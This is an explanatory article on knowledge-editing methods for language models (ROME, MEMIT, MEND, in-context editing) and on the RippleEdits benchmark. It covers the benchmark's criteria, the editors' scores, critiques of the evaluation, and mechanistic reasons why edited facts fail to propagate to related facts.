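# RippleEdits and the failure of ROME, MEMIT and other knowledge editors to propagate edits

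## How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model outputs about a chosen fact without retraining the model from scratch. Models get some facts wrong and others go out of date, but retraining a large model to update one fact, such as who is prime minister, costs far too much. Two of the best-known editors, both from 2022, are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer). Both are locate-and-edit methods. Their designers first worked out where in the network a fact seems to be stored, and the editors then rewrite the weights there, which are the numbers set during training.

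Changing one fact usually means that others should change too. If a model is edited to output that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, it should also output that Jack is the sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran et al., 2023) named such consequences the ripple effect of an edit and introduced a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them. ROME and MEMIT did poorly on it. How to interpret that failure depends on what the editors do inside the model and on what the ROME and MEMIT papers had already tested.

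### Facts, tokens and layers

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). To check whether a model has the fact, they turn the subject and relation into a prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and see whether the model predicts "Paris" next. The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

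A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. This vector is the token's running internal state, or hidden state. It passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which the authors of ROME did most of their work. Each layer adds to the state instead of replacing it:

h(after) = h(before) + a + m

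The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens' states. The term m comes from the MLP (feed-forward) layer, which works on one token's state at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the state at the end of the prompt into probabilities for the next token. Since a token's state can't draw on later tokens, the state at "Tower" contains nothing about the question that follows. Anything the model retrieves about the tower at that point has to reach the end of the prompt through attention.

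An MLP layer multiplies the state by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading this as a lookup. Each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of the second matrix is a value that the layer adds to the state in proportion to the response. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that triggered each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as text about television shows or fragments ending in "substitutes". However, a typical input activated hundreds of these key-value memories in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every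 memory in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the lookup as one interpretation of what these layers do.

### Causal Tracing

None of this settles which MLP layers matter when a model recalls a particular fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper that introduced ROME, looked for an answer with a method they named Causal Tracing. It runs the model three times on one prompt:

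- In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every hidden state.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, strong enough to wipe out much of the information about the subject. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
- In the corrupted run with restoration, they keep the noise but put one saved clean state back, at one token and one layer, and let the computation continue from there.

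If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, the restored state carries information that the answer depends on. This increase is the state's indirect effect.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from them. The new finding was the effect earlier in the prompt, in the middle layers at the subject's last token. MLP layers contributed up to 6.6 points at that token, and attention only 1.6.

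The researchers then froze the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted form. Restoring a clean state in the lowest layers no longer had any effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked almost as well as before. The middle MLP layers therefore seem to do essential processing on the subject's state before it reaches the higher layers.

Restoring the output of one MLP layer alone had a negligible effect, so the MLP figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together. This makes the evidence less precise than a single-layer edit might suggest. There are also exceptions to the average pattern. When the model recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not the last one.

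### The ROME update

If middle MLP layers store facts as key-value pairs, it should be possible to write a new pair into one of them. ROME does this in a single layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL) by changing only that layer's second matrix, W. It treats the whole vector that enters W as the key and the whole vector that leaves it as the value, whereas Geva and colleagues looked at each row separately. Suppose the edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris.

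ROME first computes a key k* for the subject. It takes N short random texts (the authors used 50), puts the subject's name after each, runs the model, and reads the vector that enters W at the subject's last token. Then it averages:

k* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is the subject, xⱼ is the j-th random text, and k(xⱼ + s) is the vector read off for that text. Averaging keeps the key from depending too much on any one context.

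ROME next computes a value v* for the new fact. It uses gradient descent to find a vector z that, when substituted for the MLP layer's output at the subject's last token, makes the model predict "Paris". The search minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the average of −log P(o* | xⱼ + p) over the prefixes xⱼ, where p is the prompt and o* the new object, so it shrinks as "Paris" becomes more probable. The second penalises any change the substitution makes to the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. The best z becomes v*, and no weight has changed yet.

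Finally, ROME writes the pair into the matrix:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

W is the old matrix and W' the new one. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in the memory. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ marks a transpose, which turns a column into a row. The old keys are unknown, so ROME uses 100,000 key vectors computed on Wikipedia text to estimate C up to a constant factor, which cancels out of the formula. The numerator v* − Wk* is the gap between the wanted value and the value the old matrix returns for k*. The denominator is a single number, so Λ is that gap rescaled. The update is a column times a row, which gives a matrix of rank one, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is named after this.

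Multiplying the new matrix by the key confirms that the edit does what it should:

W'k* = Wk* + Λ · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*

Many matrices satisfy W'k* = v*. ROME uses the one that minimizes the squared error on the old pairs, ‖W'K − V‖², where the columns of V are the old values. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is large when k resembles k* and zero when k is orthogonal to C⁻¹k*.

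For example, suppose W and C are both the 2×2 identity matrix, k* = (2, 0) and v* = (2, 3). Then Λ = (0, 0.75), and W' sends k* to v*. W' still sends the key (0, 1) to itself, but it sends (1, 1) to (1, 2.5) because that key shares a component with k*. An edit therefore changes the layer's output only where the model processes the subject's name or something with a similar key.

The released ROME code departs slightly from this formula. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that the code used the averaged key in some places and the key of the bare prompt in others. The denominator then combines two different vectors and can come close to zero, which made some edits so large that they wrecked the model. Using the same key throughout eliminated these collapses. The inconsistency matters mostly for long sequences of edits. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, fixing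 it raised the overall score only from 89.3 to 92.2 for 5,000 separate edits, but from 57.5 to 80.2 for 5,000 edits in a row.

### Thousands of edits, and an editor without a location

MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, the range identified by Causal Tracing. For every new fact, MEMIT computes the hidden state that layer 8 would need to express it. It then edits the layers in ascending order, with layer 3 supplying a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the internal states after each step, because changing one layer alters the states in the layers above it.

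Within each layer, one formula handles the whole batch:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the change to the matrix, the columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and R contains the differences between the wanted and current values. C₀ corresponds to C in ROME, multiplied by a weight that sets how much the old memories count relative to the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME imposes the new pair as an exact condition, while MEMIT only minimises a squared error over old and new pairs together. This looser condition allows a direct solution for thousands of facts at once. When ROME was applied to one fact after another, it kept working well for about 10 edits but was degrading by 32.

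*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND, which trains small auxiliary networks to edit a model. These networks take the weight change that ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact would make (the gradient) and turn it into a more targeted update. MEND has no localization step.

### The scores of 2022, and what they leave out

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* tests ROME on two datasets. The older one, zsRE, is a set of questions from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy et al., 2017) that editing researchers later adopted. Each record has a fact to insert, a paraphrase of the question, and an unrelated question whose answer should stay the same. The other, CounterFact, was written for the ROME paper and contains 21,919 false facts to which models initially assign a low probability, such as that Gazi University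 has its headquarters in Glasgow. Each fact comes with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects. In this example, the neighbours are other institutions based in Ankara, and the edited model should still place them there.

| Test, 2022 | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Facts that should not change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zsRE, GPT-2 XL unedited | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 |
| zsRE, GPT-2 XL after ROME | 99.8 | 88.1 | 24.2 |
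| CounterFact, GPT-2 XL unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| CounterFact, GPT-2 XL after ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| CounterFact, GPT-J after ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| CounterFact, GPT-J after 10,000 MEMIT edits | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

All figures are percentages, but the two benchmarks measure success differently. On zsRE, the model must rank the right answer first. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, and a neighbour passes if the old object stays more probable. The zsRE column for unchanged facts is not very informative, as Meng and colleagues pointed out, because its questions can be about any subject, while damage is most likely among related subjects. On CounterFact, which is a sharper test, ROME was the only method they tried that scored well on both paraphrases and neighbours. This was a real advance over fine-tuning, which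 on GPT-J got the edited prompt right every time but nearly 90% of the neighbours wrong.

Still, a model can pass all of these tests without inferring anything from the new fact. Paraphrases only reword the same triplet, and neighbouring prompts concern other subjects, so neither checks whether the edited model knows which country the Eiffel Tower is in once it has moved to Rome, or still has the right architect for it. Cohen and colleagues designed their benchmark to address this gap. CounterFact comes a little closer with open-ended prompts, such as one about what surrounds the university's headquarters, but it scores the resulting text by how much its vocabulary overlaps with Wikipedia articles on subjects that share the new property. Text with enough words about Glasgow would score well even if its statements contradicted one another.

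The neighbour test can also miss failures because its prompts never mention the edit. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) introduced CounterFact+, a variant that puts a statement of the edited fact before each neighbouring prompt to check whether the new object then wrongly appears in the answer.

Evaluations can overstate an editor's success even on the edited fact itself. Many later evaluations used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer's earlier tokens while it predicts the next one. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that this inflates scores because a wrong token can't cause errors in the rest of the answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let edited models write their answers freely and had another language model judge them. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the corrected version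 of ROME dropped from 96.4% to 74.1% on zsRE and from 99.6% to 83.6% on CounterFact, while some newer editors dropped almost to zero. ROME's edits mostly do work on the fact itself, so its failure to update related facts is harder to attribute to a failed insertion.

### The claim about location

From their Causal Tracing results, Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis, which places a factual association in the network's middle MLP layers, at the subject's last token. On this account, those layers take in a state that encodes the subject and output remembered properties of it. These outputs accumulate over several layers, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

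Meng and colleagues designed ROME more to test this hypothesis than to be a practical tool. They tried the edit at many combinations of layer and token, and it generalised best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, roughly where Causal Tracing had located the facts. When they edited attention weights instead, the model repeated the new sentence but failed on paraphrases. They took the match between the best editing site and the tracing results as confirmation, though later researchers have questioned whether Causal Tracing picks the right layer to edit. On their project page, they wrote "Knowing differs from saying" and named generalisation and specificity as the two hallmarks of knowing. They showcased a model that had been edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome and treated it as being there when asked how to reach it from Berlin. This is a kind of propagation, but the evidence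 for it comes from selected examples.

The ROME paper also noted that it had not examined logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and it warned that an edited model will make up plausible new facts with no basis in evidence. Most importantly for ripple effects, the associations run in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues extended the warning to symmetric relations. By their account, an edit that makes one person the sibling of another gives no reason to expect that the model will also treat the second as the sibling of the first.

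## How RippleEdits tests an edit and what it found

RippleEdits uses the sibling problem that Meng and colleagues had warned about as its running example. The edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. A model that accepts this edit should change some of its other facts and keep the rest. Cohen and colleagues generated questions about both kinds of facts for several thousand edits.

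### The ripple effect and the six criteria

Cohen and colleagues represent what a model knows as a set K of triplets (e, r, o), for subject, relation and object. An edit δ puts a new object o* in place of the old one:

δ: (e, r, o) → (e, r, o*)

The ripple effect R(δ) is the set of triplets that the model then has to add, change or delete for K to describe a world where the edit is true. The number of triplets in R(δ) is the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit, because the Colosseum's country also changes and the language spoken in Rome probably does too. Giving Prince a new sibling affects far fewer facts, and it adds an object instead of replacing one, since a person can have several siblings.

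Nobody can list every consequence of an edit, so RippleEdits tests only facts within two hops of the edited subject or object, grouped under six criteria.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Expected answer | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince | Propagation |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Member of Parliament | Propagation |
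| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe | Propagation |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe | Propagation |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Nicholas Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson | Specificity |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Mattie Shaw | Specificity |

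Logical generalization covers facts that follow from a relation's logical properties. "Sibling" is symmetric, so the new fact also holds in reverse. "Location" is transitive, so an edit that places a museum in Rome also places it in Italy.

Both compositionality criteria use two-hop questions. In compositionality I, the edited fact is the first hop. If (o, r′, z) and (o*, r′, z*) are facts about the old and the new object, the answer to "the r′ of the r of e" should change from z to z*. The model has to get from Prince to Carminowe and then recall Carminowe's profession. In compositionality II, the edited fact is the second hop. If e is the r′ of some other subject e′, the answer to "the r of the r′ of e′" should change from o to o*. The model has to get from the record label to Prince before it can use the edit.

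Subject aliasing is much closer to the paraphrase tests of 2022, because it checks the edited fact itself using another name for the subject.

### From Wikidata to test questions

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triplets. Cohen and colleagues chose 54 relations, wrote a sentence template for each by hand, and listed the other relations that depend on it. The list for "mother", for example, includes sibling, aunt and uncle. Questions about listed relations test logical generalization, and a hand-written rule computes their new answers. Questions about any other relation test relation specificity, which requires the answer to stay the same after the edit.

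The edits fall into three subsets:

- RECENT has 2,000 triplets that were new or newly changed in Wikidata in the 250 days after July 2022. They stand for real news that an older model has missed.
- RANDOM has 1,000 facts about subjects that range from obscure to well documented.
- POPULAR has 1,000 facts about subjects whose Wikipedia page was among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022.

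The edits in RANDOM and POPULAR are deliberately false. Each takes its new object from another triplet with the same relation. For example, France's capital becomes London, and Bill Gates's spouse becomes Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina.

These subsets add up to 4,000 edits, though the abstract gives 5,000. The released data seem to match neither figure. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025), a paper about training an editor to propagate facts, used 4,686 edits from the three subsets, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) counts 885 in POPULAR.

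Each edit comes with 19 to 27 questions on average, depending on the subset, and these are spread unevenly across the criteria. RECENT has almost 12 compositionality I questions per edit, while all three subsets have about one preservation question for every two edits.

Cohen and colleagues counted an edit only if the edited model produced the new object when asked directly, and they counted a question only if the model had known the relevant facts before the edit. For example, they checked that a model could name the new mother's children before they asked it for the subject's new siblings. For GPT-J, 76% of the questions on POPULAR passed this filter, but only 34% did on RANDOM. The filter rules out two simple explanations for a wrong answer, that the edit itself failed or that the model lacked the background knowledge.

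The scoring is lenient. The model writes up to 20 tokens, and the answer counts as correct if any known name of the right object appears in them. When several objects are right, naming one is enough. The score for each criterion is averaged first over an edit's questions and then over all edits.

### The scores

Cohen and colleagues ran their tests on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA (7 billion parameters), GPT-NeoX (20 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion), which all date from 2023 or earlier and are now several generations old. They compared ROME, MEMIT and MEND with in-context editing, a simple baseline that leaves the weights alone and states the new fact in the prompt. For the Gates edit, the prompt would begin "Imagine that Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina would have been the spouse of Bill Gates", followed by the test question. The word "Imagine" is included because the new fact may contradict what the model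 has learned.

The table gives selected results in percent. LG stands for logical generalization, CI and CII for the two compositionality criteria, RS for relation specificity, SA for subject aliasing and PV for preservation.

| Model, subset, method | LG | CI | CII | RS | SA | PV | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J, POPULAR, ROME | 5.5 | 44.1 | 21.0 | 22.3 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 48.4 |
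| GPT-J, POPULAR, MEMIT | 7.0 | 45.9 | 23.7 | 24.8 | 100 | 100 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, RANDOM, ROME | 53.8 | 40.8 | 49.9 | 39.4 | 93.8 | 15.2 | 48.8 |
| GPT-J, RECENT, ROME | 15.2 | 29.5 | 50.5 | 60.0 | 90.3 | 99.4 | 57.5 |
| LLaMA, POPULAR, ROME | 22.0 | 37.4 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 100 | 100 | 49.4 |
| LLaMA, POPULAR, in-context | 57.2 | 85.1 | 67.6 | 78.0 | 100 | 100 | 81.3 |
| GPT-NeoX, RECENT, ROME | 27.2 | 54.3 | 69.4 | 80.3 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 71.4 |
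| GPT-NeoX, RECENT, in-context | 48.3 | 29.0 | 62.2 | 80.7 | 100 | 99.4 | 69.9 |

The averages overstate how well the editors update related facts. ROME averages 48.4% with GPT-J on POPULAR, but only 23.2% on the four criteria other than subject aliasing and preservation. Subject aliasing tests little beyond the edit itself, and the preservation score is based on few questions.

Similar averages can also hide opposite results. ROME's overall score is 48.8% on RANDOM and 48.4% on POPULAR, but its logical generalization is 53.8% on RANDOM and 5.5% on POPULAR, while its preservation is 15.2% on RANDOM and 99.0% on POPULAR. Cohen and colleagues suggest that logical consequences are harder for popular subjects because so many facts are connected to them. A POPULAR subject appears in 115 Wikidata triplets on average, and a RANDOM subject in 13. That may be part of the reason, but the subsets also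 differ in their mix of relations and in how many questions survive the filter. In-context editing on GPT-NeoX shows a similar drop in logical generalization, from 78.6% on RANDOM to 37.5% on POPULAR, so the gap can't come only from the way ROME changes weights.

The relation specificity scores are probably the most worrying. The filter kept only facts that the unedited model had right. After a ROME edit, GPT-J correctly answered only 22.3% of the questions about unrelated properties of a popular subject, though it had passed 78.9% of CounterFact's tests on neighbouring subjects. The damage is worst close to the edit, which CounterFact didn't test. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirms this with tests of five editors, including ROME and MEMIT, on GPT-J. On average, 64.7% of the facts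 that should have stayed the same were right before the edit and wrong after it.

In-context editing did much better. With LLaMA on the POPULAR subset, it scored 81.3% against ROME's 49.4%, and it scored higher on every criterion where ROME had room to improve. Averaged over the three subsets, its lead was 29 points on LLaMA and about 12 on GPT-NeoX. ROME scored slightly higher in only one direct comparison, GPT-NeoX on RECENT (71.4% against 69.9%), because in-context editing did badly on compositionality I. In-context editing also needs a model that follows the prompt. On GPT-2 and GPT-J, at most 20% of the edits could be tested with it, so Cohen and colleagues reported no in-context editing scores for those models.

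ROME did better on larger models, from a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 up to GPT-NeoX. But in-context editing on LLaMA was competitive with in-context editing on GPT-3, which is 25 times its size, so model size isn't the only factor.

The weight editors are also weak on different criteria. On GPT-2 XL, averaged over the subsets, MEND beat ROME on logical generalization, 39.1% to 26.5%. But MEND scored only 17.0% and 13.6% on the two compositionality criteria, while ROME scored almost 38% on both.

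### What the wrong answers look like

Cohen and colleagues checked whether these scores reflect a failure to spread, in which the edited fact changes but related facts stay the same. They took 200 failed questions for each of six settings (ROME and in-context editing, each on GPT-2, GPT-NeoX and LLaMA) and sorted the answers by hand.

| Setting | Old answer | Abstention | Wrong or unrelated text |
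| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-2, in-context | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX, in-context | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA, ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA, in-context | 11% | 71% | 18% |

An abstention is an answer such as "unknown" or "a mystery". In every setting, at least 68% of the failures were abstentions or other wrong answers, and the rest were the old answer. So even when an edit fails to propagate correctly, it usually stops the model from giving its old answer about the related fact.

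The 68% needs correcting because the sample came from all failed questions, including specificity questions. The old answer is the right one on those questions, so a failure there can never count as "old answer". The old fact therefore probably survived in a larger share of propagation failures than the table shows. Cohen and colleagues give no breakdown by criterion, so it is unclear how much larger.

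Abstention also explains why GPT-3 did worse than the much smaller LLaMA on logical generalization with in-context editing (31.0% against 57.2% on POPULAR). GPT-3 abstained in 49% of a sample of 100 answers to such questions, compared with 28% for LLaMA. For an edit like the Gates marriage, declining to answer may be the more sensible response, but the benchmark counts it as a failure.

### Different questions for different methods

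The filter makes the scores easier to interpret but harder to compare, because each combination of model and method is tested on its own set of edits and questions. A method that succeeds on few edits is scored only on those, and they may well be the easy ones. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), between 18 and 99 of 100 POPULAR edits passed the check, depending on the condition, and the paper warns against comparing the scores without allowing for this.

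So a selection effect could explain some of in-context editing's lead, but probably not all of it. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reran RippleEdits with identical subjects for every method. Retrieval, which fetches the new fact and puts it in the prompt, still beat every weight editor in the comparison, scoring 39.6% on GPT-J and 43.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. These scores are far below the 81.3% from the original LLaMA test.

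Liu and colleagues dropped the filter so that every method faced the same questions, but many of those questions concern obscure people and places the model knows nothing about. A model that has never learned who Keir Starmer's siblings are can't name the siblings of the British prime minister, however well it has learned that Starmer holds the office. This is a fair criticism of the raw dataset, but it applies less to the 2023 scores, because the original filter was meant to remove such questions.

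Missing background knowledge doesn't explain the weakest results either. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) kept only the questions whose linking facts the model could supply itself. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, edited with a variant of MEMIT, scored 19.5% on logical generalization with this filter and 19.3% without it. Adding the linking facts to the prompt raised the score only to 33.1%.

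### Answers that can be copied

Liu and colleagues also found that 31.9% of the test answers appear word for word in the sentence that states the edit. That figure includes the specificity questions; among the propagation questions alone, it is 46% (1,373 of 2,959). A model could answer these questions correctly by repeating the new object whenever the subject comes up. In their experiments, ordinary further training on the new sentence raised accuracy on these questions from 11.6% to 76.0% and lowered it on the other propagation questions from 9.2% to 7.8%.

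That is a serious flaw in any score that pools the questions. It does less harm to the original comparison, because the share of questions whose answer is the inserted object varies by criterion: 100% for subject aliasing and compositionality II, 55% for logical generalization and 12% for compositionality I. If copying that object drove the scores, compositionality II should be the easier of the two-hop criteria. On POPULAR it is harder, both for ROME on GPT-J (21.0% against 44.1%) and for in-context editing on LLaMA (67.6% against 85.1%). ROME mostly failed to produce the object it had inserted when the question identified the subject through another fact.

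The compositionality I scores may be too high for a different reason. Cohen and colleagues don't describe removing questions for which the old and new objects give the same answer. If Prince's old and new siblings had the same profession, a model would answer correctly without using the edit.

### Whether the right answer exists

These results assume that the expected answers are correct. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 random questions by hand and found that 98.5% were grammatical and all made sense, meaning that the types matched (a question about a capital had a country as its subject, for example). The check didn't cover whether the expected answers follow from the edits.

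Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that often nobody can say what follows from an edit. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should take in new information. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, the edit doesn't settle whether both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Edits also come without a source or context that would help to choose. Many consequences are only probable. A newly discovered species that turns out to be a vertebrate may or may not be venomous, and even experts could disagree about the odds.

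RippleEdits avoids some of this by using consequences that are certain under its rules. For example, an alias refers to the same person, and any sibling of Prince is a sibling of the label's founder. But the objection does apply to logical generalization and relation specificity, as the paper's own example shows. The illustration of the six criteria requires Prince's mother to stay the same after the edit. Yet under one of the rules in the dataset description, if e′ is a sibling of e, then the mother of e′ is also the mother of e, which would give Prince a new mother. Dong and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity for fathers. If A becomes the sibling of B, either A gets B's father or B gets A's, but not both. It is unknown how many questions this affects.

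In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to an unstated assumption that everything the edit doesn't directly contradict stays true. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo. "The Eiffel Tower is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan" are each compatible with the edit, but they can't both be true alongside it. They also found that language models' answers about related facts became less certain when a prompt stated such an edit, and more certain when it described an event that could have caused the change. Some of the abstentions in RippleEdits may have the same cause.

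The RECENT subset best answers these objections. Its edits are real facts, so most of their consequences are also real rather than imagined by a rule-writer, and Hase and colleagues themselves suggest testing editors on facts newer than the training data. ROME did poorly on this subset too. On GPT-J, it scored 15.2% on logical generalization and 29.5% on compositionality I, and lost 40% of the unrelated facts about the subject.

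Hase and colleagues also built a test in which the right answer is known exactly. They trained a small transformer with 83 million parameters on sentences about an invented world where some properties make others more likely. For example, where a person was educated affects their likely occupation. A Bayesian model fitted to the same sentences gave the correct probability of every related fact after an edit. They edited the transformer by fine-tuning its MLP layers with a rank-one update. It learned the new facts perfectly, and its predictions about other subjects hardly changed. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question about the same subject, the transformer gave the new answer only 1% of the time. This figure is weak evidence about larger systems, because the model was tiny and the editor wasn't ROME. It does show that propagation can fail almost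 completely even when the right answer is known.

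## Why edits do not spread, and what spreads them better

ROME changes what one MLP layer outputs for a particular key, which comes from the subject's name. The edit can help the model answer a related question only if that question produces a similar key at the same layer.

### The edit follows the subject's name

A simplified version of the ROME formula illustrates this. Suppose every key has length one and C is the identity matrix. The layer's output for a key k then changes by

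(k* · k)(v* − Wk*)

Here k* is the edited subject's key, and v* − Wk* is the full change that the edit makes for that subject. The dot product k* · k measures how similar a prompt's key k is to k*. A prompt with a similarity of 0.9 gets 90% of the change, and one with a similarity of 0.1 gets 10%. These percentages are not exact in a real model, because keys differ in length and C is not the identity. Also, 90% of the change in one layer may not become 90% of the change in the answer.

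An edit can carry over to an alias because "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" probably produce similar states by the middle layers. But if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a reversed question such as "Which tower stands in Rome?" produces the key for Rome, and the edit barely changes the output for that key.

Informal tests of ROME on GPT-2 and GPT-J are consistent with this. After the edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote about the tower as a Roman landmark as long as the prompt named it. When a prompt asked about Rome without naming the tower, the model wrote about the Colosseum, and when a prompt started from Paris, the model still placed the Eiffel Tower there. After another edit attached the answer "French" to Jeff Bezos, the model gave that answer whenever the prompt contained his name, but not when the prompt called him the founder of Amazon. These tests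 illustrate the problem, but they used a few hand-picked prompts on old models, so they don't show how common it is.

Similar keys don't guarantee related meanings either. In the same tests, an edit about where cheese comes from had no effect on the French word "fromage", yet it shifted the model's probabilities for cheddar and other named cheeses.

Keys also help explain why ROME damages other facts about the subject. When the question comes after the subject's name, its wording can't affect the key, so the edit applies in full whichever property the question is about. ROME's search for v* preserves what kind of thing the subject is, but not other properties such as its architect or height. This probably accounts for much of ROME's poor relation specificity on RippleEdits.

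An edit can damage facts about other subjects when their keys share a component, such as one that marks a word as a proper noun. Before making an edit, Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, computed keys for 10,000 entities and removed the directions that most of them shared from the edit's key. They restricted the new value in a similar way. Their edits disturbed unrelated facts less and still succeeded about as often. A narrower key makes an edit more precise, but it doesn't help the edit spread to questions that start from a different subject.

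### Two-hop questions use other layers

Suppose an edit changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. GPT-J still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso held citizenship. The prompt never mentions Spain, but one might expect the model to work out "Spain" internally and then use the edited fact.

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that GPT-J does work out "Spain", but only after the edited layers. On this account, the model recalls a fact asked about directly in shallow MLP layers, at the subject's token. When the same fact is an unstated later step, the model recalls it in deeper MLP layers, at the last token of the prompt. Editors in the ROME family change only the shallow layers, so the deeper ones still supply the old answer.

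Zhang and colleagues drew their evidence from MQuAKE, a benchmark whose questions chain two to four facts. They first used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's state to show which words the model would predict from it. At the last token of two-hop prompts, the hidden subject ("Spain") peaked in layers 15 to 17 and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. Prompts that named the subject outright did not show the earlier peak.

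They then tested whether the hidden subject affects the answer. They altered the state at the last token so that it no longer favoured the hidden subject's words, while changing its scores for other words as little as possible. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the right answer. Doing the same with an unrelated word had no clear effect. When they altered only the MLP output, the effect appeared in layers 17 to 21, all above the layers that MEMIT edits in GPT-J.

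If this account is right, an edit should help when the edited fact is the first hop and fail when it is the second. After an edit with PMET, a variant of MEMIT, GPT-J correctly answered 64.29% of questions when the edited fact came first and 2.93% when it came second. The unedited model had scored 50.62% and 41.72%, so a difference in difficulty can't explain most of the gap. In a larger test, when the edited fact came last in the chain, the edited model still gave the old answer to 41.85% of questions, compared with 44.27% before the edit.

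RippleEdits only partly supports the account. On its POPULAR subset, ROME did worse on GPT-J when the edited fact was the second hop, as predicted. On RANDOM and RECENT, it did better in that case, possibly because the answer to such a question is the inserted object, so a model that produces this object too readily will sometimes be right by accident.

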